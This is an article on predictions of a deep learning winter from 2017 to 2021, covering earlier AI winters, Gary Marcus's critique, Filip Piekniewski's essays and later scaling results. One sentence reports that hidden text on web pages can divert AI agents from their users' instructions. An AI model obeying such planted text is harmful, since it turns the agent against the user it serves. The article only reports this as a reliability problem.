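# Predictions of a deep learning winter, 2017 to 2021

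## AI winters and the state of deep learning in 2017

An AI winter is a period of years when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. Historians usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993, though they differ on the dates. Between 2017 and 2021, several researchers warned that another was likely, or at least that the boom in deep learning was less justified than people thought. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had grown in about five years from a marginal area of computer science into a central part of the technology industry. Few people outside the field had yet heard of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT and Claude.

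### The two winters

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to people in the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other researchers. Lighthill found some respectable work in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but he was scathing about the attempt to join the two in general-purpose robots. He wrote that discoveries had not had the promised impact in any part of the field.

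His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine the items in a store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself. A program that must plan ten steps ahead with ten options at each step has ten billion sequences to search, and a computer twice as fast can search less than a third of a step further. Programmers avoided this problem only by building in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow task, as with a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds. Speech recognition that learned from examples looked feasible for a vocabulary about the size of the ten digits.

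The survey caused a severe loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. It is much less clear whether it caused a winter anywhere else. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the research council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, at Edinburgh. The American cuts of the same years came instead from a 1973 decision by Congress to bar the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, from funding work without a direct military use. Famous laboratories suffered, but the field grew. Membership of the main AI interest group in the Association for Computing Machinery rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. It is therefore doubtful that the 1970s count as a winter if the definition requires interest to fall as well as funding.

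Nobody seriously doubts the later winter, which followed a boom in expert systems. These programs store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chain them to reach conclusions. The leading example was XCON, which began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into workable configurations. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

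The market collapsed because the systems cost too much to keep running. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, describes companies that bought software to replace scarce experts and then had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital needed 59 technical staff to look after its own systems. The programs could not learn, and they became unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered. Senator notes that firms selling general tools for building expert systems also found that customers wanted finished products that already included the knowledge, which was the expensive part. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle. By 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak, so Haigh counts two decades of winter where others count six years.

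### What the 1984 panel predicted

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel by describing a worst case in which DARPA's vehicles "fail to roll", Japan's rival computing programme and every start-up fail, and researchers rename their projects to hide what they are. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". He thought even a mild version was unlikely, but most of what he described happened within about five years.

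Popular histories credit two of this panel's speakers, Roger Schank and John McDermott, with describing a chain reaction in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows, funders make deep cuts, and serious research ends. Umbrello (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *AI Winter*, attributes the sequence to a later writer, the AI researcher Daniel Crevier. That looks right, because the two speakers argued for something else. In the transcript, printed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Schank calls the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had barely studied the subject. He feared that the groups would disappoint, the companies' presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and the government's research money would disappear.

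John McDermott, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointment would cut off funds. He said buyers might misjudge what the systems could do, how easy they were to build, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes, but in each case he expected them to come away better informed and still willing to pay. An audience member objected that companies training their staff from one book and a tutorial did have high hopes, and controlled much of the money. Ron Ohlander, DARPA's representative, expected government funding to hold up and probably grow.

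Schank's account came closest, and it also fits the period after 2012 better than the popular chain does, because large companies were by then paying for much of the research themselves. If he was right about the mechanism, pessimism among researchers and in the press matters much less than whether those companies get something they can use. Even so, in December 2019, during the boom, the blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* reprinted parts of the old transcript as a fair description of how many AI researchers were feeling.

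### How deep learning works

IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how cheap general-purpose computers contributed to the collapse of expert systems and later made it possible for neural networks to succeed. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds the results and passes on a number based on the sum. Deep learning means training a network of many such layers by adjusting the connection strengths, or parameters, to reduce its error on examples.

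The network that made the method famous was AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented to the field. The brightness and colour values of a photograph go in at one end. Out of the other come 1,000 scores, one for each category the network can name, such as a breed of dog or a kind of vehicle. At first the connection strengths are random and so are the answers. Training then repeats a short cycle:

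1. The network scores a batch of photographs.
2. A formula compares the scores with the correct labels and gives a single number for the error, E.
3. A procedure called back-propagation works from the last layer to the first and calculates, for each connection strength w, how much E would change if w changed slightly. Mathematicians write this slope as ∂E/∂w.
4. Each strength moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error: w becomes w − η × ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.

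The network learns what a leopard looks like from labelled examples. After enough rounds of training, its early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to more complicated shapes. AlexNet had five convolutional layers, which slide the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture so that they can detect a pattern wherever it appears, and three further layers that combined the results. Krizhevsky and colleagues, in a 2017 reprint, report training it on 1.2 million photographs. On pictures it had not seen, its first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five guesses all were wrong 17.0% of the time. That was considerably better than any earlier system, and a variant won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

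AlexNet used supervised learning, which means that people had labelled every training photograph with the right answer. Labelling takes time and money, and some tasks, such as reading medical scans, need a specialist to do it. Self-supervised learning needs no human labels. The network predicts one part of the raw data from the rest, for example the next word of a sentence from the words before it, so the data already contain the answer. Steps 2 to 4 stay the same, but more examples are available because any text on the internet can be used.

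Most of the celebrated results of 2017 depended on labelled data, so a critic could reasonably think that the supply of labels would limit deep learning. Researchers already knew of self-supervised training, which doesn't need human labels, but it had not yet produced anything the public would notice. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the same year.

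### Results and promises by 2017

By 2015 the best networks misidentified fewer than 5% of images on the ImageNet test when allowed five guesses per image, roughly the error rate of a practised human. In October 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their system transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professionals did. Google moved its translation service to neural networks that autumn. The best-known result was in Go, a board game with far too many positions for a computer to search exhaustively. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. It had trained first on records of human games and then by playing against itself, using the result of each game in place of human labels.

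These were advances on problems that had resisted decades of work (Lighthill had called the money spent on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted), but they were narrow. AlphaGo could only play Go, and a network trained to label photographs could not transcribe a telephone call.

Prominent researchers and executives made broad claims about what AI could do or soon would do. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote that year that AI could probably automate, now or soon, almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. These claims resembled those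 made about AI in the 1980s. In March 2018 an essay in the history journal Technology's Stories argued that the hype was drowning out discussion of the field's early errors and so raising the risk of repeating them.

### Three different claims

Critics who answered these promises often conflated three claims: that deep learning may have limits it cannot pass without help from another method, that progress may slow down, and that money and interest may collapse. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can establish a limit with experiments showing that a network keeps failing at something however much data and computing power it gets. A slowdown should appear in a series of results over time. Evidence of a collapse has to come from investment figures rather than experiments on neural networks.

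Deep learning can have real limits without a collapse in investment. Suppose a firm sells a classifier like AlexNet to warehouses for sorting 1,000 kinds of spare part. The network cannot name a part that was missing from its training photographs, and another million photographs of the same 1,000 parts will not help. But the warehouses stock only those parts and the classifier saves them money, so they renew the contract every year. The firm's investors profit and invest more. Relational databases, which came to market at about the same time as expert systems, are a large-scale historical example. A database returns what people have stored in it and what follows by fixed operations, without understanding any of it. Companies bought databases anyway, and Haigh counts Oracle, the best-known supplier, among the world's most successful businesses.

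Funding can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the method, as it did when the 1973 act of Congress cut support for American AI laboratories. Predicting a winter from a demonstrated limit therefore also requires an argument about what funders expect, whether the limit prevents them from getting it, and how long they will wait.

The term "winter" is also so vague that almost any forecast can be defended after the fact. In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, proposed defining a winter as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment. He said that fading excitement alone does not count, and he put the chance of such a fall by 2030 at 5%. By this definition, a flat year, a few bankruptcies or a bad month for technology shares would not be a winter.

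Corporate AI investment passed $252 billion in 2024, according to the Stanford AI Index figure that Senator cites, so a fall from that year's level would have to reach about $126 billion to meet the threshold. That would still be more than a hundred times the 1985 estimate for expert systems, before adjusting for inflation. Because the threshold measures a reversal, an industry can meet it after a long boom and still be far larger than when the warnings began. The threshold also leaves out public interest, which has to be judged separately.

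The main warnings examined below, in order of date:

- **1 January 2018:** Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, publishes dated forecasts for self-driving cars, robots and AI, many of them much later than the industry's own.
- **2 January 2018:** Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argues in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that the method has limits and needs to be combined with others.
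- **May 2018:** Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision and robotics, argues in the essay *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way* that progress is already slowing and that a collapse will follow.

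## Experiments on what neural networks could not do: Gary Marcus's 2018 paper

Gary Marcus, a psychologist interested in how children learn language, had been testing neural networks since the 1990s and had run a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He thought it would have to be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that handles unfamiliar problems as flexibly as a person does. He also wrote that the method was unlikely to disappear, and shouldn't. His claim is mainly about the limits of deep learning, and he mentions a slowdown only in passing, for instance when he quotes the Google researcher François Chollet on diminishing returns.

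### Ten concerns and their common root

Marcus listed ten concerns and traced most of them to neural networks' poor performance at extrapolation, where a new case is unlike any they have trained on. The networks do well at interpolation, where a new case lies between cases they have trained on.

Four of the concerns follow almost directly. Networks need enormous numbers of examples. What they learn in one setting transfers poorly to a slightly different one. They work best in a stable world, where new cases resemble past ones. Odd inputs also fool them easily. One captioning system described a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator.

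Another four concern things that Marcus thought networks had no good way to represent: the nested structure of sentences, the difference between cause and correlation, facts that people already know, and what a text implies without stating. He wanted systems with explicit variables, as in algebra, because a rule written with variables applies to any value, including new ones. In his example, a person told once that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can then say whether a friend has one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition.

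The other two are practical. It is hard to see why a network gave a particular answer, and engineers struggle to build dependable larger systems from parts that come with no guarantees.

### The identity function

The clearest evidence is an experiment that Marcus ran in 1997. He trained small networks with one hidden layer to output the same number they were given. The inputs and outputs were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and every number in the training set was even.

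| Number | Input | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, in the training set | 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 6, new but even | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 15, new and odd | 1111 | 1111 | 1110, which is 14 |

The networks copied some even numbers that were not in their training data but failed on all the odd ones. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference.

The last binary digit causes the failure, because it is 0 in every even number and 1 in every odd one. Back-propagation changes the strength of a connection in proportion to the slope of the error, ∂E/∂w = x × δ, where x is the value of the input unit and δ is the error signal at the unit on the other end. The last input was 0 in every training example, so the slope was always 0 and its connections kept their random starting strengths. The correct value for the last output was also always 0, so training pushed that unit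 towards giving 0 for any input. Given 15, the network copied the first three digits and put a 0 at the end. The connections into each output unit adjust separately, so learning to copy the first three digits did not help the network copy the fourth.

An obvious objection to this test is that two rules fit the training data perfectly: "return the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0". People choose the first because they have seen copying thousands of times and have probably never seen the other rule. The experiment therefore shows that a network with no earlier training lacks this expectation, but not that it could never learn it from broader training. Marcus did try training his networks on odd numbers in a different context first, which didn't help, but the networks were tiny and the extra training was narrow.

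### Newer evidence from 2017

Marcus relied mostly on other people's experiments to argue that the problem had survived twenty years of improvement. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested networks that answered questions by highlighting words in a passage. Given a paragraph about quarterbacks, one network correctly picked out John Elway. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl", and the network gave a wrong answer. Across sixteen models, adding such sentences cut mean accuracy from 75% to 36%. The networks seem to have been matching words in the question to similar words nearby.

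The result was similar for Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball and a paddle. DeepMind had trained a network to play it very well, and a popular video credited the network with realising that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at Vicarious, a robotics company, found that a more efficient successor to that network failed when they changed the game slightly, by moving the paddle to a different height or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that the network had never learned what a wall or a paddle was.

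Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks could combine familiar words in new ways. They trained recurrent networks, the usual kind for language at the time, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. They trained some networks on "jump" only by itself, but on many other verbs with "twice". These networks almost always failed on "jump twice". The same kind of network did well when the test commands differed only a little from the training commands.

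These are good experiments, and they establish what the networks of 2017 could not do, but they may not show a limit of deep learning in general. Marcus discussed an objection from Tom Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). Marcus granted that nobody had formally proved such a limit and that deep learning was still evolving, but he thought the evidence was suggestive enough.

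The weakest part of the 2018 paper is its treatment of self-supervised learning, the approach favoured by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In one example, a network learns by predicting the next frame of a video. Marcus called such methods useful but did not think they brought networks closer to open-ended inference. Five months later OpenAI released the first GPT, a network trained in this way to predict the next word of a text.

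### A winter, if driverless cars disappoint

Marcus counted another AI winter among the biggest risks of hype. Executives were investing because of promises like Andrew Ng's, and Marcus thought they might be disappointed, especially given how badly computers understood language. Facebook had launched a personal assistant, M, with much publicity in 2015, but had already cut it back to a few tasks such as calendar entries. Marcus wrote that if driverless cars also disappointed, by proving unsafe at scale or never reaching full autonomy, "the whole field of AI could be in for a sharp downturn" in popularity and funding.

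Marcus's forecast is very hard to prove wrong because it was conditional, used the word "could" and gave no date. The mechanism it proposed could still be wrong. By late 2025 Marcus himself was writing that few of the investments in driverless cars had succeeded, so by his own account something like the condition had been met. AI investment had not collapsed, partly because the next wave of products came from language, which he had named as the most likely source of disappointment.

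Marcus feared a winter, but he worried more that researchers would get stuck refining one accessible kind of model and neglect riskier ideas.

### The concerns in 2025 and 2026

LLMs have overcome the schmister problem of learning a word from its definition. Given the definition, a chatbot can say whether a 14-year-old sister qualifies. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 already included examples of the model using an invented word in a sentence after reading one definition. The identity function is no longer an obstacle either. An LLM that reads a few even numbers paired with themselves, followed by 15, will answer 15, because its immense training text included examples of copying. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that a standard transformer, after training on many small artificial languages, combined new words about as systematically as people did.

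The amount of training data needed, however, has grown. An LLM can use a definition after reading it once only because it has already trained on a large part of the internet. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that LLMs "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Marcus's examples of common-sense questions included whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Current chatbots answer them easily, but this is weaker evidence of common sense because the questions have been in print since 2015 and the models may have trained on them.

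The kind of mistake that critics report has changed, though. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. In late 2025 Marcus's new example was a chatbot that failed badly on a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. That error is still silly, but much less basic. Common sense has become much less of a problem for AI, although Marcus told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that AI still could not follow a new film as reliably as an average viewer.

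Open-ended reasoning has changed the most. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 AI agents that exchanged messages, ran code and read a stored copy of the web. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's staff guided the search, moving agents from other problems and passing useful ideas between groups.

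On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers.

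Nobody had published either proof for a model to learn from. If the proofs count as interpolation because the models only recombined known techniques, then so does most human mathematics, and the term no longer identifies anything that networks can't do. The proofs are also relevant to the schmister problem, since long mathematical arguments depend on terms that the writer defines once and then uses throughout.

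These mathematical results are weaker evidence about the inferences Marcus had in mind in 2018, such as working out a character's intentions from indirect dialogue. A proof checker can verify a model's proofs during training, but no program can verify its interpretation of a novel in the same way. After OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a step towards AGI, or might just make clever use of Lean and synthetic data, "with no generality whatsoever". He complained, fairly, that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure for anyone to tell which.

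**Transparency.** This concern persists and now extends to the new proofs. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard on how hard it is for people to gain any understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

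A computer can check such a proof line by line, but nobody can check the network that wrote it in the same way, which was Marcus's original complaint. Anthropic researchers made some progress in March 2025 by tracing intermediate steps inside one of the company's models. They found, for example, that it selected a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. They said their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

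Models have become harder to fool with misleading input, but the problem remains. In October 2024 six researchers at Apple applied Jia and Liang's idea to school arithmetic problems, adding a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that some of the fruit in the question was smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, though by much less in the strongest model. Marcus told Hoffmann that the paper showed basically the same thing as his own early experiments. The models Apple tested are now old, and the best current ones would probably do much better.

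In a more serious version that has appeared since, hidden text on a web page diverts an AI agent from its user's instructions. In 2025 developers could make such attacks less likely to succeed but could not rule them out. That December, the neurosymbolic AI researcher d'Avila Garcez described reliability as a persisting problem (d'Avila Garcez 2025, *Neurosymbolic AI*).

### Marcus's own verdict

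Marcus went further in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He argued that scaling, meaning larger networks with more data and computing power, might already be near diminishing returns, and that bigger models were becoming more fluent but not more trustworthy. He also cited a contest at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, in which a program built entirely from explicit rules beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

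ChatGPT appeared eight months later. In March 2024, Marcus reviewed the essay statement by statement in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked most of the statements "still true" and judged the whole essay "right on the money". He would have changed only the title, softening it slightly to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them.

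That is too generous. Some of the statements he marked as true concern "genuine comprehension", for which he offered no test. Others require reliability, and he has a much better case on those. But the title meant that progress was running out, and he concedes much of what his critics had said with the change he would make to it. Four months later, in Marcus (2024), *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, he made the bolder forecast that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it would not disappear completely. It had not flamed out by late 2026.

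In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) called ChatGPT a trillion-dollar experiment that had failed, citing hundreds of models that had kept making the same kinds of error, including confidently making things up. He reasonably describes a persistent fault, but it means the experiment failed only if success meant AGI. Within a year, similar technology had settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations.

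### The dispute over neurosymbolic AI

Marcus now argues that the successes prove he was right in 2018 to recommend hybrids of neural networks and explicit rules, logic or programs, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In April 2026, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He described a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it nested if-then rules with 486 branch points, and called it a "massive vindication". He also counts running code and using other software tools as neurosymbolic.

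Many researchers share Marcus's view. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports a 2025 survey in which the vast majority of members of the main American AI association said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. Hybrid systems can also need far less data. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, built one in which a network recognises objects and a rule-based program reasons about how they are arranged. Mao says a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task, and the hybrid needs a tenth as many.

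By contrast, Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told Nature that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". He argues that, since the 1950s, general methods with more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built in.

The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code in 2026 and found ordinary code that retries badly formed requests, repairs stray characters and discards settings the program doesn't recognise. This clerical work is useful, but the neural network still decides what to write. In the Navier–Stokes case, the agents found their proof before the translation into Lean began, and the translation took another 17 hours. Conventional software may have helped the agents during the search, since they could run code, but Lean was used to confirm the result.

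In 2018 Marcus proposed using deep learning for perception and symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. In Claude Code and the Navier–Stokes work, the network does most of the inference and abstraction, while conventional software executes, checks and tidies up its output. If any combination of deep learning and symbolic systems counts, he was right, but he deserves little credit for the prediction because in 2016 AlphaGo had already combined neural networks with a search through a tree of possible moves.

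The broad definition causes Marcus another difficulty. He recommended symbols partly as a cure for unreliability, but in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he says that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted.

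## Signs of a slowing trend: Filip Piekniewski's 2018 essay and what followed

Filip Piekniewski concluded from the pace of new results that the deep learning boom was running out. He was then working on computer vision at Koh Young Research America, according to *Get ready for AI winter* (2018), a June interview with him on the podcast Data Science at Home. In *AI winter is well on its way*, posted on his blog on 28 May, Piekniewski (2018) saw signs of a "huge decline in deep learning", and probably in AI as a whole. He gave no date and said he had no idea how deep the winter would be. The essay drew nearly 250,000 views in five months, and Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) cited him for the view that deep learning had slowed.

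### The signs he saw

Piekniewski thought that prominent researchers had gone quiet and cited a count of Andrew Ng's tweets, though one person's tweets are almost no evidence about a field. Ng posted 0.802 times a day in 2016, 0.668 in 2017 and 0.263 in the first months of 2018. But he had also posted only 0.320 times a day in 2015, about half his 2014 rate, just before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He also had an ordinary reason to post less in 2018, because he was busy starting companies, as Piekniewski mentioned that October.

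Piekniewski also saw fewer striking results. DeepMind had done nothing he found breathtaking since AlphaGo Zero, its Go program that learned without human games, and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had drawn only brief attention. Results over time are the right kind of evidence for a slowdown, but AlphaGo Zero was only seven months old when he wrote. Two weeks after the essay, OpenAI released the first GPT, which hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

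Researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France to secure grants, and Yann LeCun had moved from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist. Piekniewski took this as a hint that Google and Facebook were losing interest. If he had been right, this would have been the most important point in the essay, because Schank's 1984 account of a winter began with disappointed companies. But a change of job title is weak evidence about a budget, and governments were adding money. France had promised €1.5 billion for AI two months earlier.

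Piekniewski's best evidence came from self-driving cars, where companies had missed their deadlines and a test car had killed a pedestrian. He noted from California's official records that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without a disengagement, meaning that the autonomous mode switched off and a human took over. This is good evidence about self-driving cars, but his prediction of a winter also required disappointment over cars to end investment in everything else that used deep learning.

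### OpenAI's chart of computing power

The technical part of the essay was about scaling. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had published a chart of the computing power that went into training well-known systems. It had grown about 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Piekniewski thought OpenAI meant the chart to show how well deep learning scales, and he wrote that it "indicates the exact opposite". His argument went roughly as follows:

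1. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters. Networks 1,000 times larger probably existed by 2018, but they were not 1,000 times as capable.
2. Image classifiers had made most of their gains with about ten times AlexNet's computing power, and had levelled off by 100 times.
3. Extra computing power achieves little without at least ten times as many examples.
4. In practice, only simulated games can supply that many examples, because a program can play them without end.
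5. Enlarging networks will therefore not produce much that is useful in the real world.

The chart did not include performance, so it could not show whether the extra computing power was improving results. For performance, Piekniewski relied on what he knew of ImageNet, where classifiers' scores had indeed flattened. But scores on any test flatten as they approach 100%, and he himself had called ImageNet "effectively solved".

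He repeated the argument with numbers in *AI update, late 2019*. He wrote that the computing power used for training was doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year, so it had grown some 10,000-fold since 2015 while accuracy on ImageNet had "barely moved". But the 10,000-fold growth was in the largest training runs of any kind, which were mostly for games, and the image classifiers used a small fraction of that computing power. Piekniewski conceded that ImageNet accuracy was probably not the best measure, but still found the contrast striking.

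The premise about data weakened his forecast the most. It was already doubtful for images, since in the same month as the essay Facebook researchers set a new ImageNet record with a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, using hashtags as rough labels. It was wrong for text, because self-supervised learning can use unlabeled text from the internet.

Piekniewski had come close to anticipating this. He wrote that a label contains very little information compared with the image it describes, so a network easily learns accidental patterns. As a remedy, he proposed training networks to predict everything a camera sees, which is self-supervised learning applied to video, and he had designed such a network, the Predictive Vision Model. But he did not discuss what the same approach might achieve with text and a great deal of computing power.

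### GPT-3 as a test

Piekniewski asked whether a network 1,000 times bigger than AlexNet could give "qualitatively better results" and answered "Apparently not". OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, exactly two years after the essay. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet. It trained by predicting about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token served as a label, and AlexNet had 1.2 million labels.

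This comparison is loose because an image classifier and a language model differ in design and task. The GPT-3 paper contains a better one, between eight versions of nearly the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Tom Brown and colleagues trained these models and gave each a few worked sums followed by a new one to solve. The version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right only about half the time. The largest got all the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones, an improvement that came from size rather than a new method for arithmetic.

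Four months before that, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured how the error of a language model falls as it grows. When data and computing power are plentiful, they found that

L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a fall of 16%. A thousand times as many cut it by about 41%. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and for computing power, in the last case over a range of more than ten million to one.

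These formulas describe diminishing returns, because each further 16% reduction in error requires ten times as many parameters. Piekniewski was right about that, but he mistakenly treated diminishing returns as if the gains had stopped. The error kept falling, and modest reductions in it brought new abilities that people were willing to pay for. The formulas don't predict which abilities will appear, and hardly anyone foresaw them in 2018. But researchers at Baidu had published similar curves for translation, speech and images in December 2017, so some of the evidence against him was available when he wrote.

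### The trend from 2020 to 2026

In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the largest models were trained on too little text for their size. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed one four times as large. By 2024 Meta was using more than 15 trillion tokens, and people were again worried about data, this time that it would run out. Ilya Sutskever told a conference that December that this kind of training would end because there is only one internet. Around the same time, the press reported that larger models at several companies had improved less than hoped.

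Companies then turned to problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. A model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model also uses more computing power while answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind.

This is quite close to learning from games, where a program can score every attempt, so Piekniewski had a point about where unlimited data comes from. He thought this made the method useless outside games, but it also worked for programming, which companies pay a great deal for, and for mathematics. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Gains from one way of scaling may well have slowed around 2024, but progress as a whole did not.

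### A forecast without a date

Some readers took Piekniewski to mean that the hype was fading. In a follow-up, *AI winter – Addendum*, he replied that it was "cracking" but that everything still looked fine on the surface. In October 2018, in *AI winter – update*, he added that hype is "a lagging indicator of what is actually going on". By that reasoning, the fact that tickets for NIPS, a leading AI conference, had sold out within minutes was not evidence against him.

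Unemployment is a lagging indicator that often keeps rising after a recession has ended. Economists can say this because they measure output separately and know roughly how long the delay is. Piekniewski never said how long the delay should be, and he counted nearly everything as support for his view. In 2018 he took researchers' quiet as a sign that enthusiasm was running out, and in May 2019, in *AI circus, mid 2019 update*, he took bold announcements as a sign that the bubble was bursting and had reached its "blowoff phase".

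Several of his more specific judgments soon proved wrong. In October 2018 he noted that AI still could not solve Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. OpenAI solved it within days, and to his credit he added a note saying so. He also enjoyed the defeat of OpenAI's Dota 2 program by human professionals. The program beat the world champions the following April, which he did not mention in his May update.

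In that update he called the Ontario government's cut to AI spending "the first serious frostbite" of the winter. He saw no use for GPT-2, OpenAI's second language model, beyond amusement, and suspected that OpenAI was becoming a profit-making company because it could no longer raise money as a charity. His suspicion was understandable, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that the company had no idea how it would ever earn revenue, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to do so. Two months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

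By November 2019 Piekniewski expected electricity bills to end the growth in computing power, because the energy needed for each calculation was falling more slowly than before. Electricity did become a serious constraint, but companies responded by buying much more of it. In April 2020, a month before GPT-3 appeared, he wrote in *DeflAition* that he expected the pandemic's economic damage to have a huge impact on AI.

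In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, published eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, Piekniewski (2021) admitted that the end of the deep learning hype was taking longer than he had expected. He described the hype as already deflating strongly, and he was "still pretty convinced" that the failure of self-driving cars would finish it off. He cited a paper on networks' failure to learn whether two shapes are the same or different, but not GPT-3, then a year old.

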